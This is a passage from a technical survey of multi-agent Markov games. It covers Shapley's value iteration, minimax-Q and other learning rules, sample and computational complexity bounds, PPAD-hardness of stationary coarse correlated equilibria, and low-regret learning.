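p = (2 − c)/(3 − 2c)  and  val = (2 − c²)/(3 − 2c).

The matrix is symmetric, so the hider picks L with the same probability. Starting from v = 0, Shapley's iteration gives:

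| Round | Worth of a miss, c | New value | Probability of L |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| 2 | 0.600 | 0.911 | 0.778 |
| 3 | 0.820 | 0.976 | 0.868 |
| 4 | 0.879 | 0.988 | 0.902 |
| Limit | 0.891 | 0.990 | 0.911 |

In a single round, the seeker searches L two thirds of the time. In the full game this rises to 91%, because a miss is worth 0.891 to the seeker. The hider loses only 0.109 more when found at L than after a miss, but 1.109 more when found at R, so it will risk R only if the seeker rarely looks there.

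If the seeker kept using the single-round probability of 2/3, the hider would always choose L, and the seeker would earn (2/3)/0.7, or about 0.952. Looking only one round ahead therefore lowers the seeker's payoff by about 0.04 per game.

The contraction bound guarantees only that the error falls by a tenth each round. At that rate, the error would take 44 rounds to fall below 0.01, but in this game it takes four. Convergence is faster because a change in the future value matters only if the seeker misses and the game continues, which happens just 16% of the time at equilibrium. Near the limit, each round therefore multiplies the error by about 0.9 × 0.16, or 0.15.

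### Why the proof fails for general-sum games

When the players' rewards don't sum to zero, a matrix game can have several equilibria with different payoffs. The matrix game at the door has three, so its value is undefined without a rule for choosing among them.

Step 1 of the proof can fail even if the equilibrium is unique. Suppose agent 2 chooses Left or Right and agent 1 has no choice. Agent 2 gets 1 from Left and 1 + δ from Right, while agent 1 gets 10 from Left and 0 from Right. If δ moves from −0.001 to 0.001, agent 2 switches to Right and agent 1's payoff drops by 10. A tiny change in the estimated future can cause a large change in the next estimate, so the estimates need not converge as the process repeats. This can't happen in a zero-sum game, because if agent 2 is almost indifferent between two actions, agent 1 is almost indifferent about which one agent 2 takes.

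Ozdaglar and colleagues also object that each round of a general-sum version would require finding an equilibrium of a general-sum matrix game at every state, which is computationally hard.

### Learning from play

Shapley's iteration requires the reward function and the transition probabilities, whereas learning rules estimate what they need from experience. These rules differ in how much each player must observe and in whether their guarantees cover the final policies or only averages over the whole run.

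**Minimax-Q**, from Littman's 1994 paper, is the closest to Shapley's method. It stores an estimate Q(s, a₁, a₂) of every matrix entry. After the players take actions a₁ and a₂ in state s, receive reward r and arrive in s′, the rule moves one entry part of the way towards a new estimate:

Q(s, a₁, a₂) ← Q(s, a₁, a₂) + β [ r + γ val(Q(s′, ·, ·)) − Q(s, a₁, a₂) ]

The step size β shrinks over time. With one agent and a maximum in place of val, this update is Q-learning, a standard algorithm. The player has to observe the state, its own reward and both actions, and know that the game is zero-sum, because val is the value of a game in which the opponent's reward is the negative of the player's. The estimates converge to their equilibrium values with probability 1 if the players try every pair of actions in every state infinitely often and the step sizes have an infinite sum but a finite sum of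 squares.

Minimax-Q learns about the game but does not adapt to the opponent's habits. If the hider always chose R, a seeker who had learned the equilibrium policy would still earn 0.990, although searching R every time would earn 2. Bowling and Veloso proposed in 2001 that a good learning rule should be both *rational*, meaning it finds a best response to an opponent who settles on a stationary policy, and *convergent*, meaning it reaches an equilibrium when everyone uses it. Minimax-Q is convergent but not rational. Ozdaglar and colleagues therefore regard it more as a way to compute an equilibrium than as a rule that self-interested players would adopt.

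**Fictitious play with slow value updates**, by Sayin, Parise and Ozdaglar, is designed to have both properties. Robinson proved in 1951 that the frequencies of the players' actions in ordinary fictitious play converge to an equilibrium in zero-sum matrix games. In the Markov version, each player keeps a record of the opponent's behaviour in each state and its own estimate Q̂ᵢ of that state's matrix. On each visit to a state, the player plays a best response to the record, then updates the record and the estimate.

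Because the matrices change while the players learn to play them, the rule changes Q̂ᵢ more and more slowly relative to the record. After c visits to a state, for example, the record can move a fraction 1/(c + 1)^0.6 of the way to the latest observation, while Q̂ᵢ moves by a fraction 1/(c + 1). The matrices are almost fixed on the timescale of the record, so the players are nearly playing an ordinary matrix game.

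A further difficulty is that neither player knows the game is zero-sum, so their separate estimates Q̂₁ and Q̂₂ need not sum to zero during learning. Let D be the largest absolute value of Q̂₁ + Q̂₂ over all states and actions, and let v̂₁ and v̂₂ be what the players expect to earn from their best responses. The proof shows that fast learning eventually brings v̂₁ + v̂₂ to at most λD, for any fixed λ between 1 and 1/γ. Since the true rewards cancel, the slow update then moves Q̂₁ + Q̂₂ towards a value no larger than λγD. With γ = 0.9 and λ = 1.05, this bound is 0.945D, so D keeps shrinking until the estimated games are zero-sum too. From then on, the slow updates follow Shapley's iteration.

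If the players know the rewards and transition probabilities and observe each other's actions, their records and estimates converge to an equilibrium with probability 1, provided that play visits every state infinitely often. The seeker's game would have to restart after each find to meet this condition. Players who don't know the model can learn from observed rewards and transitions, but then they have to explore by acting at random with some small probability ε. Their values end up within

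ε (1 + γ)/(1 − γ)³ × (the sum of both players' largest absolute rewards)

of the equilibrium values. For γ = 0.9 and rewards of at most 2, this is 7,600ε. With 1% exploration the bound is 76, although no value in such a game can exceed 20, so it guarantees nothing. A guaranteed error of 0.1 would require exploring about once in 76,000 steps. The real error may be far smaller, but this theorem doesn't establish that.

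**Decentralised Q-learning**, by Sayin, Zhang, Ozdaglar and co-authors, needs even less information. A player observes only the state, its own action and its own reward, and may not know that it has an opponent. It can't record the opponent's actions, so it estimates the value q(s, aᵢ) of each of its own actions directly. It chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(q(s, aᵢ)/τ), where the temperature τ controls how random the choice is.

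A player who favours some actions gathers more evidence about them and updates its estimates for the others less often. The rule corrects for this by dividing each update by the probability of the action just taken. If the player takes one action a tenth as often as another, the estimate for that action moves ten times as far per update, so on average all estimates move at the same rate. As in the previous rule, the player updates its estimate of each state's value more slowly than its estimates for the actions.

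In the limit, the error in the values is at most proportional to τ times the logarithm of the number of joint actions, and each player's time-averaged policy is close to an equilibrium policy. The error vanishes if τ falls to zero at a suitable rate. Neither result bounds how long learning takes, and Ozdaglar and colleagues listed finding such bounds as an open problem in 2022.

**Independent policy gradient** drops the value tables. Each player adjusts the probabilities in its policy in whatever direction increases its own reward, which it can estimate from its own actions and rewards. If both players do this at the same speed, they can circle for ever. In the single-round seeker game, let p and q be the probabilities with which the seeker and the hider choose L. The equilibrium is p = q = 2/3, and gradient steps of size η are

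p ← p + 3η(q − 2/3),  q ← q − 3η(p − 2/3).

Each step multiplies the squared distance from the equilibrium by 1 + 9η². With η = 1/30, the distance grows by about half a percent per step, and the players' strategies spiral outwards until they reach the limits of 0 and 1.

Daskalakis, Foster and Golowich addressed this in 2020 by giving the players unequal step sizes. The fast player stays close to a best response, so the slow player in effect improves its own worst case. They proved a bound on how quickly this works, but it applies to the slow player's policies over the whole run, not to the last one. Ozdaglar and colleagues point out that this requires a form of coordination, because the players have to agree on who will be slow.

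**Optimistic methods** make the last policy converge. An optimistic player extrapolates, using twice the current gradient minus the previous one. In the single-round game with η = 1/30, this turns the outward spiral into an inward one, and in the long run the distance shrinks by about half a percent per step. Wei, Lee, Zhang and Luo proved in 2021 that an optimistic rule for discounted Markov games brings the players' current policies close to an equilibrium at a known rate. Cen, Wei and Chi obtained a similar result by adding a small reward for randomness and using extragradient steps, in which a player tries a step, measures the gradient there and then applies it from the original point.

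Convergence of the last policy matters in engineering because engineers usually deploy that policy. However, both methods need exact or accurately estimated values for each action against the opponent's current policy. To estimate these values from play, both players have to hold their policies fixed for many steps at the same time, which real adversaries have no reason to do. This is less of a problem if one designer trains both players in simulation.

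All these guarantees assume a table with an entry for every state. They do not cover programs that use neural networks for large games, and opponents can sometimes exploit agents trained by self-play.

### How much data an equilibrium requires

The tightest sample bounds apply when the designer has a simulator that can start from any state and try any pair of actions. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) gives these bounds for games that last H steps, with S states, A₁ and A₂ actions for the two players and rewards between 0 and 1. The aim is to find a pair of policies such that neither player can gain more than ε by changing policy alone, whatever the starting state.

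The direct approach is to sample every pair of actions equally often in every state and at every step, estimate the transition probabilities, and solve the estimated game as if it were the true one. Ignoring constants and logarithms, this takes about

S A₁A₂ H⁴/ε²

samples. It is wasteful because it learns about every pair of actions, including those that neither player would use. Q-FTRL, which Li and colleagues published in 2022, needs only about

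S (A₁ + A₂) H⁴/ε².

In this method, each player treats its opponent as unpredictable and learns only about its own actions. The player favours actions that have done well so far, with a penalty for relying on too few actions and a bonus for those it knows little about. The resulting policies determine which samples to draw next, whereas in single-agent learning it is often enough to spread the samples evenly.

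With 10 states, 10 steps, 100 actions per player and ε = 1, the first formula gives a billion samples and the second gives 20 million. The second can't be improved much, because Chen and colleagues also show that every method needs at least S max(A₁, A₂) H⁴/ε² samples in the worst case, up to a constant factor. The H⁴ factor is therefore unavoidable in the worst case, and doubling the length of the game multiplies the data needed by sixteen.

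Players who learn by playing can't freely choose which state to start from. V-learning, which works in this setting, needs an amount of data that grows only with the size of the larger of the two action sets, but its dependence on H is worse than optimal. Ozdaglar and colleagues note that the policies it produces for zero-sum games are non-Markov, so the players must remember more than the current state and step.

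### How much computation an equilibrium requires

For a fixed discount factor γ, such as 0.9, Shapley's iteration is efficient. It needs about log(1/ε)/(1 − γ) rounds to reach error ε, and each round solves one small linear program per state. The main obstacle in many engineering problems is the number of states, since ten machines with ten positions each have ten billion joint states.

The bound on the number of rounds becomes impractically large as γ approaches 1. A discount factor of 1 − 2⁻⁵⁰ takes only about fifty binary digits to write, but gives a bound above 2⁵⁰. Computer scientists therefore ask whether an algorithm's running time can stay moderate however close γ is to 1.

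Simultaneous moves also make exact solutions difficult, because a game's value can be irrational even when every number in the game is a simple fraction. The value of the seeker's game, for example, is (5 − √3)/3.3. Exact results therefore concern turn-based games, in which only one player chooses at each state. The value of the matrix at each state is then a maximum or a minimum, and optimal policies need no randomness.

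Much of this work is about mean-payoff games, turn-based games where the players care about the long-run average reward. Unlike the Big Match, where the players move simultaneously, these games always have optimal stationary policies. The table shows the best known running times as of late 2026.

| Game | Best known running time |
|---|---|
| Turn-based, discounted, γ fixed | Strongly polynomial |
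| Turn-based without chance, mean-payoff or any γ | Strongly polynomial |
| Turn-based with k chance positions, mean-payoff or any γ | Polynomial for each fixed k |
| Turn-based with any number of chance positions, mean-payoff or any γ | Quasipolynomial |
| Simultaneous moves, any γ, approximate values | Quasipolynomial |

*Strongly polynomial* means that the number of arithmetic operations is at most a polynomial in the numbers of states and actions, however large or precise the rewards are. *Quasipolynomial* times grow like n^(log n), or with some other power of log n in the exponent. For n = 1,000, n^(log₂ n) is about 10³⁰, which is far smaller than 2ⁿ (about 10³⁰¹), but a quasipolynomial algorithm can still be far too slow to run.

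Hansen, Miltersen and Zwick proved the result for fixed γ in 2013. Their method, strategy iteration, fixes one player's policy, computes the other's best response, switches the first player to better actions where they exist, and repeats. The bound on its running time grows with 1/(1 − γ), so it is of little use when γ is close to 1.

For decades, no one knew a polynomial algorithm for solving mean-payoff games without chance, although their solutions are easy to verify. Dorfman and Zwick (2026), in *Strategy recovery for Mean-Payoff Games is as hard as solving them*, describe these games as one of the simplest combinatorial problems of this kind. They also prove that knowing the value of every position makes finding optimal policies no easier, up to polynomial factors. In discounted turn-based games, by contrast, a player who knows the values can find an optimal policy by looking one move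 ahead.

On September 25, 2026, OpenAI published a deterministic quasipolynomial algorithm for mean-payoff games without chance. On October 5 it extended the result to games with chance, using an algorithm that finds the positions of non-negative value in 2^O((log L)²) steps, where L is the length of the input. An unreleased OpenAI model wrote the papers, which are part of a family of results in *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue on the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow's website.

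The same month, Soleymani and Farina (2026), in *A Quasipolynomial Algorithm for ℓ∞ Contractions*, reached quasipolynomial time by a different method that also covers simultaneous moves. Unlike OpenAI's algorithms, which use the structure of the games, this one works for any map that contracts in the way Shapley's operator does. It starts with a cube that must contain the vector of state values. For each state, it finds which of two opposite faces it can safely push inwards by an eighth of the cube's width, so each round cuts the width to seven eighths, however close γ is to 1. To choose the faces, the algorithm solves problems with at most half as many states and combines many of their answers by majority vote. These answers are reliable only when the true value is very close to a face. For d states, the total time is at most log(1/((1 − γ)ε)) raised to a power of order log² d.

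In November, Lu, Xiao and Fang (2026), in *A Polynomial Algorithm for Stochastic Mean-Payoff Games*, proved that turn-based games with a fixed number k of chance positions have a strongly polynomial algorithm. With k = 0, this settles the old question about mean-payoff games without chance. The algorithm has three parts:

1. For discounted games without chance, it keeps a policy for each player and computes what each policy guarantees. The true values lie between the two guarantees. Each update at least halves the largest gap, and the gaps that can occur fall into a limited number of size ranges, so after polynomially many updates the gap must be zero. The number of updates doesn't depend on γ.
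2. To handle a chance position, it replaces the position with an end point of unknown worth x and solves the remaining game with x left as a symbol. Whenever the calculation needs to know whether x is above or below some number, it solves the game once more with that number in place of x.
3. For mean-payoff games, it computes a discount factor so close to 1 that the optimal discounted policies are also optimal for the long-run average.

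The first part relies on a construction from OpenAI's strongly polynomial algorithm for linear programming, published on November 24. The algorithm solved a problem that Huiberts, in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, calls one of the two big open problems in optimisation.

Each chance position roughly squares the running time, so a game of size N with k chance positions takes N^O(2^k) time. Five chance positions multiply the exponent by about 32. The result is useful for games with very few chance positions, but in most Markov games in engineering nearly every transition is random.

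## Computing equilibria when interests are mixed

Shapley's iteration relies on the fact that every zero-sum matrix game has a single value. When interests are mixed, the natural substitute is to find a Nash equilibrium of the matrix game at each state and use each agent's payoff in that equilibrium. Hu and Wellman (2003), in *Nash Q-Learning for General-Sum Stochastic Games*, turned this idea into a learning rule called Nash-Q. Each agent estimates the value Qⱼ(s, a) of every joint action a to every agent j, so it has to observe the others' rewards as well as its own. After joint action a leads from s to s′, it updates

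Qⱼ(s, a) ← Qⱼ(s, a) + β [ rⱼ + γ Nashⱼ(Q(s′)) − Qⱼ(s, a) ]

where Nashⱼ(Q(s′)) is agent j's payoff in an equilibrium of the matrix game formed by the current estimates at s′.

Nash-Q converges if the agents keep trying every joint action in every state, the step sizes shrink suitably, and the matrix games that arise during learning meet a strict condition. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), these games must either all have a global optimum or all have a saddle point, and the agents must use that equilibrium in their updates. At a global optimum, every agent gets its highest possible payoff. A saddle point, as *Reinforcement Learning for Finite Space Mean-Field Type Games* (2024) defines it, is a Nash equilibrium in which each agent would benefit if any of the others deviated.

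The doorway game meets neither condition. It has no global optimum, because each robot prefers to go first. "Robot 1 first" isn't a saddle point, because robot 1 would suffer a collision if robot 2 went too. The symmetric equilibrium isn't one either, because a robot's payoff would fall from 0.68 to 0.60 if its partner always went. A designer also can't check either condition in advance, since both concern estimates that appear only during learning.

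The condition is sufficient but not necessary. Hu and Wellman tested Nash-Q on two small grid games that violate it. The rule always converged in the game with one set of equilibrium action values, but sometimes failed to converge in the game with three. Agents that use different equilibria in their updates are in effect estimating values under different future play.

### A game in which action values are not enough

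Agreeing on an equilibrium would not solve the whole problem. *Cyclic Equilibria in Markov Games* (Zinkevich, Greenwald and Littman, 2005) presents a game in which value iteration fails even though there is only one stationary equilibrium. The state determines which of the two players acts, and γ = 3/4. The table lists player 1's reward first.

| State | Who chooses | Keep | Send |
|---|---|---|---|
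| 1 | Player 1 | 1, 0, and stay in state 1 | 0, 3, and move to state 2 |
| 2 | Player 2 | 3, 1, and stay in state 2 | 0, 0, and move to state 1 |

If player 1 sends, player 2 prefers to send. Player 1 then prefers to keep. But if player 1 keeps, player 2 prefers to keep too, and player 1 then prefers to send again. So no pair of deterministic stationary policies is an equilibrium, even though the players never move simultaneously and have nothing to conceal from each other.

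In the stationary equilibrium, each player must be indifferent between its two actions. Keeping for ever is worth 1/(1 − 0.75) = 4 to player 1, so sending must also be worth 4. State 2 must therefore be worth 4/0.75 = 16/3 to player 1. If player 2 sends with probability q, state 2 is worth 7 − 4q to player 1, so q = 5/12. Player 1 must send with probability 2/3, by the same reasoning applied to player 2.

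The action values don't contain these probabilities. In state 1, both actions are worth 4 to player 1, so the values show that it is indifferent but not how often it should send. If player 1's reward for sending rises from 0 to 0.25 and its reward when player 2 keeps rises from 3 to 3.25, player 2 has to send with probability 1/2 instead of 5/12, but every action value for both players stays the same. Zinkevich and colleagues proved that for every game of this kind there is another with the same action values but a different equilibrium. An algorithm that derives its policy from action values alone must therefore give the wrong policy for at least one of the two games.

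Value iteration doesn't even find the right values. If it starts from zero, the players' preferred actions soon repeat every five rounds. With player 1's choice in state 1 first and player 2's choice in state 2 second, they are:

keep, keep → keep, keep → send, keep → send, send → keep, send → back to the start.

Each round of value iteration adds a step at the beginning of the game, so the players must follow this list in reverse. If they repeat the reversed list forever, neither can gain by deviating. Zinkevich and colleagues call this a cyclic equilibrium. Depending on the point in the cycle, player 1 gets between 5.2 and 6.8 in the state it controls, and player 2 gets between 4.3 and 4.7 in the state it controls. The stationary equilibrium gives each player only 4 in its own state.

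Such cycles were common in randomly generated games. In 26% of simultaneous-move games with ten states and three actions per player, all eight versions of value iteration that Zinkevich and colleagues tried failed to reach a stationary equilibrium. One version reached a cyclic correlated equilibrium about 99% of the time.

### What PPAD-hard means

These failures concern one family of algorithms. To show that no algorithm is likely to be fast in every game, computer scientists compare equilibrium problems with other problems that seem hard.

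The class PPAD describes the difficulty of computing equilibria better than NP-hardness does, because an equilibrium always exists and is easy to check. Its defining problem, End of the Line, can be pictured using a building with 2ⁿ rooms, each with at most one door in and one door out. A short program gives the next and previous room for any room number. Room 0 has a door out but no door in. The path from room 0 must end, because the building is finite and a path that looped back would enter some room by a second door. The task is to find any room, other than room 0, where a path starts or ends. Following the path always works, but with n = 100 it could take about 10³⁰ steps, and no known method is always fast.

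A problem is PPAD-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for End of the Line. It is PPAD-complete if it also belongs to PPAD, meaning that it is at most polynomially harder than End of the Line. Finding a Nash equilibrium of a two-player matrix game is PPAD-complete. A Markov game with one state and γ = 0 is a matrix game, so finding a Markov perfect equilibrium is at least as hard.

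Deng, Mguni and colleagues (2021), in *On the Complexity of Computing Markov Perfect Equilibrium in General-Sum Stochastic Games*, proved that having many states doesn't put the problem in a harder class. Let gᵢ(s, aᵢ) be the amount that agent i would gain by always taking action aᵢ in state s, or zero if it would not gain. Their proof adjusts every agent's policy by the rule

πᵢ(aᵢ | s) → [ πᵢ(aᵢ | s) + gᵢ(s, aᵢ) ] / [ 1 + Σ_b gᵢ(s, b) ]

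which shifts probability towards better actions. The rule leaves a joint policy unchanged exactly when it is a Markov perfect equilibrium. A policy that the rule barely changes is an approximate equilibrium, and End of the Line can encode the search for such a policy.

### Why a coarse correlated equilibrium is easy with a clock

In a matrix game, a designer can avoid this difficulty by accepting a coarse correlated equilibrium (CCE) instead of a Nash equilibrium. The unknowns are the probabilities π(a) of the joint actions. They must be non-negative, sum to 1 and satisfy

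Σₐ π(a) [ rᵢ(a) − rᵢ(aᵢ′, a₋ᵢ) ] ≥ 0  for every agent i and every action aᵢ′.

All these conditions are linear, so a linear program finds a solution in time polynomial in the size of the payoff table. A Nash equilibrium also requires the agents to choose independently, which makes each π(a) a product of unknown probabilities and the conditions nonlinear.

Backward induction extends this method to Markov games if the policy can depend on the step number:

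1. Choose a number of steps H large enough that later rewards hardly matter.
2. For the last step, find a CCE of the matrix game of immediate rewards at every state, and record what it gives each agent.
3. For the step before, add γ times the expected recorded value of the next state to each immediate reward, and find a CCE of the new matrix games.
4. Repeat until the first step.

The result is a CCE of the whole H-step game. Suppose no agent can gain by deviating from the plan from step h + 1 onward. Then an agent that deviates at step h gets at most its deviation payoff in the step-h matrix game, which the linear program ensures is no higher than its payoff from following the plan. With γ = 0.9, an error of 1% and ten states, the calculation requires one linear program per state at each of 46 steps, or 460 in total.

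Backward induction makes the same calculations as value iteration, but it keeps the policy from every round instead of only the last, so the policies don't need to converge. In the keep-or-send game, it records the cycle of policies.

For Nash equilibria, each step would still require finding a Nash equilibrium of a matrix game, which is PPAD-hard in general. In turn-based games, however, only one agent chooses at each state, so computing a nonstationary Nash equilibrium only requires picking that agent's best action at each step.

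### Why a stationary equilibrium is hard

A stationary policy uses the same probabilities on every visit to a state. The values of future states therefore depend on the probabilities the algorithm is trying to choose, so it has no last step from which to work backwards. The incentive conditions multiply unknown probabilities by unknown values, so they can't be constraints in a linear program.

Daskalakis and colleagues proved that, for some constant ε > 0, finding a stationary ε-approximate CCE that holds from every state is PPAD-hard, even with two agents who take turns and a discount factor of γ = 1/2. The problem is therefore hard for any approximation up to that constant, and even when agents are less patient than in most applications.

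Turn-taking matters in the proof because only one agent's action counts in each state, so a shared signal has nothing to coordinate there. The agents can randomise independently with the same overall probabilities and get the same values. Every stationary CCE therefore yields a stationary Nash equilibrium, so proving that stationary Nash equilibria are hard to find proves that stationary CCEs are too.

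To show that finding an approximate equilibrium is hard, Daskalakis and colleagues start from a circuit whose nodes hold numbers between 0 and 1. Its gates add, scale or compare these numbers, allowing for small errors, and the connections can form loops. Finding numbers that satisfy every gate is PPAD-complete. The proof turns each gate into a few states with two actions each, and the probability of one action represents the number at a node. The rewards and transitions force these probabilities to satisfy the gate, much as player 1 must send with probability 2/3 to keep player 2 indifferent in the keep-or-send game. An approximate equilibrium of the whole game therefore gives a solution of the circuit.

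Loops in the circuit make the problem hard, since without them one could evaluate the gates in order. A stationary policy can represent a loop because play can return to a state and the same probabilities apply again. Under backward induction, each step depends only on later steps, so no loop can form.

| For two agents | Matrix game | Markov game, policy may use a clock | Markov game, stationary policy |
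|---|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | PPAD-complete | PPAD-hard, but polynomial with turn-taking | PPAD-complete |
| CCE | Polynomial | Polynomial | PPAD-complete |

The proof left open whether the problem is hard only because turn-taking makes a CCE equivalent to a Nash equilibrium. *The Complexity of Computing Coarse Correlated Equilibria in Markov Games* (Farina, Kontogiannis and colleagues, July 2026) shows that the problem is also hard in games where correlation can matter. In these games both agents affect the rewards, but one agent, the controller, determines all the transitions. Finding a stationary CCE that holds from every state is still PPAD-complete, even with two actions per agent, a fixed small error and any fixed γ of at least 1/16.

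In their construction, the other agent earns 1 whenever it matches the controller's action, so it copies the controller. The controller's immediate reward does not depend on its own action, so it chooses based on how the action affects the next state. These incentives make the agents' choices solve a circuit, even if a shared signal correlates those choices. The result also makes it unlikely that anyone will find an equivalent of Shapley's contraction for these games, because finding one would have consequences in complexity theory that researchers consider implausible.

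The hardness disappears with a small change to the permitted policies, in which the agents draw one shared random number at the start and use it to select a deterministic stationary policy for each agent. Farina and colleagues point out that low-regret learning rules find a CCE of this kind efficiently. Only the controller's policy affects how often each state occurs, which makes every agent's learning problem linear. However, the plan isn't Markov, because the shared number links the agents' behaviour across states and visits.

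### Two assumptions behind related results

The results so far require an equilibrium to hold from every state. The weaker version limits only the average gain over the starting states. It is more relevant to learning, because agents can't learn what to do in states they hardly ever reach.

A small average gain still allows large gains in a few states, so a few gates in the circuit can fail. If the game has S states and is equally likely to start in each, an average gain of at most c/S means that no state has a gain above c. Daskalakis and colleagues could therefore prove hardness at accuracy c/S directly. For a fixed accuracy, they had to assume that the circuit problem stays PPAD-hard when a small fraction of the gates may fail. This is the PCP-for-PPAD conjecture, which *Fixed Sets and the Hardness of Computing Correlated Equilibria* (2026) states for circuits where each node feeds at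 most two gates and any set of gates up to a fixed fraction may fail.

Babichenko, Papadimitriou and Rubinstein proposed the conjecture in 2016. In *Fisher Markets with Approximately Optimal Bundles*, Deligkas, Hollender and colleagues (2026) describe two criticisms of results that depend on it, namely that the conjecture might be false and that a direct proof of the results might make it unnecessary. They answer the second by finding a market problem that is hard only if the conjecture holds. They also prove that several versions of the conjecture are equivalent, including one for the kind of circuit that Farina and colleagues use.

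In 2026, OpenAI announced a proof of the conjecture. Panageas, Shein and colleagues (2026) note in *Exploring the Tractability Frontier of Hylland–Zeckhauser Models* that the proof covers the original, stronger form, in which translating the problem into a circuit makes it only slightly longer. Panageas and colleagues still state their result as conditional on the conjecture. If the proof holds, neither hardness result for stationary CCEs needs the extra condition, and finding a stationary CCE of the weaker kind is also PPAD-hard at a fixed accuracy, in turn-taking or single-controller games.

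PPAD-hardness alone doesn't specify how long an algorithm must take, so lower bounds on running time use the exponential time hypothesis for PPAD. This hypothesis assumes that End of the Line takes about 2ⁿ steps, where n is the size of the program describing the rooms and the exponent may be divided by a power of log n. Under this assumption, Rubinstein proved in 2016 that finding an approximate Nash equilibrium of a two-player matrix game takes quasipolynomial time at some fixed accuracy. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hardness Amplification for Approximate Nash Equilibrium with Constantly Many Players*, extended this to every fixed error below 1, on a payoff scale from 0 to 1, if the game has enough players.

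The original exponential time hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem. *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that OpenAI announced a refutation on October 26, 2026, with a version for the proof checker Lean, and a preprint by Anthropic's Claude presents another. Deng, Li and colleagues explain that the algorithms in these refutations only divide the exponent by a power of a logarithm, which the PPAD version of the hypothesis already allows. For example, dividing an exponent of 1,000 by log₂ 1,000 lowers 2¹⁰⁰⁰ steps to about 2¹⁰⁰, which is still far too many to carry out. The announced results therefore don't refute the PPAD version, although they are a reason to be less confident in hypotheses of this type. The hardness of stationary CCEs doesn't depend on the PPAD version.

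### What hardness means for a designer

PPAD-hardness means that no algorithm solves every game in polynomial time unless all PPAD problems have polynomial-time algorithms, which no one has ruled out. The same limit applies to learning rules, because if agents could always learn a stationary CCE quickly, a computer could simulate them to solve End of the Line quickly.

The results concern the worst case. The games in the proofs encode circuits, and a game that models a warehouse or a road junction may have a very different structure. The designer can still solve a particular game and check the answer by computing each agent's best response to the others' fixed policies, which requires solving an ordinary MDP.

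If that fails, the simplest solution is often to let the policy depend on the step number. Some learning rules find nonstationary CCEs without being given the game in advance. The policy needs a separate table for each step (46 in the example above), and the agents need synchronised clocks and a shared source of randomness.

The designer can also choose rewards that make the game easier to solve, such as rewards that make it a zero-sum game or a Markov potential game. Farina and colleagues mention another tractable case, in which one agent controls all the transitions but only the other agents' actions affect the rewards. For example, a dispatcher might decide which area a group of robots works in next, while everyone's reward depends only on the area and on what the robots do there. The robots can't influence where they go next, so one linear program per area finds a CCE for them, and the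 dispatcher then faces an ordinary MDP.

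## What independent learners reach when interests are mixed

A planner who knows the whole game can find a coarse correlated equilibrium (CCE) by backward induction, if it can also install the result in every agent. Independent learners have no planner. Each adjusts its policy from its own experience while the others do the same, and often the policies never settle.

### Learning rules that miss the equilibrium

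In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. Player 1 wins 1 from player 2 if the coins match and loses 1 if they differ, so the only equilibrium is for both to randomise evenly. If both follow the gradient of their own payoff in infinitely small steps, they circle the equilibrium at a constant distance. With steps of any finite size, they spiral outwards, as in the single-round seeker game.

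Optimistic steps fix this in zero-sum games, but games with mixed interests can be unstable in other ways. Suppose two agents choose real numbers x and y, and earn 2xy − x²/2 and 2xy − y²/2. Agent 1's best response is x = 2y and agent 2's is y = 2x, so the only equilibrium is x = y = 0. The gradients are 2y − x and 2x − y. From x = y = 1, each step of size 0.1 increases both numbers by 10%, so the agents keep moving away from the equilibrium. Only starting points with x = −y lead to it.

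Mazumdar, Ratliff, Jordan and Sastry showed in 2020 that policy gradient can fail in a similar way in linear-quadratic games, a standard model in control engineering. They gave conditions under which it almost surely avoids the Nash equilibrium and generated many games that meet those conditions. In their simulations, the policies cycled, and the average over a cycle was not an equilibrium.

A better learning rule can't remove the problem entirely. Game theorists call a rule *uncoupled* if an agent's adjustments don't depend on the other agents' rewards. In 2003, Hart and Mas-Colell studied uncoupled rules that are smooth and deterministic, run in continuous time, and depend only on the current strategies and the agent's own payoffs. They proved that no such rule leads to a Nash equilibrium in every game, even among games that have only one. An agent that doesn't know the others' rewards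 can't tell whether they are playing best responses. Whenever its own strategy is a best response, it must stay put, because the current strategies might be the equilibrium. But at an equilibrium where everyone randomises, all of an agent's strategies are best responses to the others, so an agent that has drifted away alone has no reason to return.

The theorem does not apply to rules that search at random. In 2006 Dean Foster and Young described one that keeps two players close to a Nash equilibrium most of the time, although neither observes the other's actions or payoffs. Each player tests a strategy for a while and picks a new one at random if the player's regret is too high. This search can take a very long time.

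Knowing everyone's rewards may not help much either. Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026), in *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria*, note that convergent rules exist. For example, the players can compute an equilibrium and move straight towards it, but then the first step is as hard as finding the equilibrium. No known rule both converges in every game and has only steps that are easy to compute. Biggar and colleagues conjecture that such a rule would give a polynomial-time algorithm for every problem in PPAD, even if the rule took exponentially many steps to converge. They have proved the weaker result that PPAD would equal its subclass CLS if the rule also came with an easily computed measure of progress that improved at every step.

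### What low regret achieves in a matrix game

Agents that never reach a Nash equilibrium can still reach a CCE on average. Suppose they play a matrix game for T rounds, with joint action aₜ in round t. Agent i's regret is

Regᵢ(T) = max over actions a′ of Σₜ [ rᵢ(a′, a₋ᵢ,ₜ) − rᵢ(aₜ) ].

Let π(a) be the share of rounds in which the agents played joint action a. Dividing the regret by T gives

Regᵢ(T)/T = max over a′ of Σₐ π(a) [ rᵢ(a′, a₋ᵢ) − rᵢ(a) ],

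which is the most agent i could gain by abandoning the plan π for a fixed action. If every agent's average regret is at most ε, the record of play is therefore an ε-approximate CCE.

An agent can keep its regret low whatever the other agents do. Some learning rules use only the payoff of the action just taken and guarantee a regret of about √(TA) over T rounds with A actions, up to logarithms. With 10 actions and 100,000 rounds, the average regret per round is about 0.01. Swap regret is a stricter measure that compares each action with the best replacement for that action. If every agent's average swap regret goes to zero, the frequencies of their joint actions approach a correlated equilibrium.

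The coarse correlated equilibrium (CCE) is a property of the whole record of play, and the agents' current policies may keep cycling. To use the CCE after training, the agents need shared randomness to draw the same past round, and each then repeats its own action from that round.

### Why states break the argument

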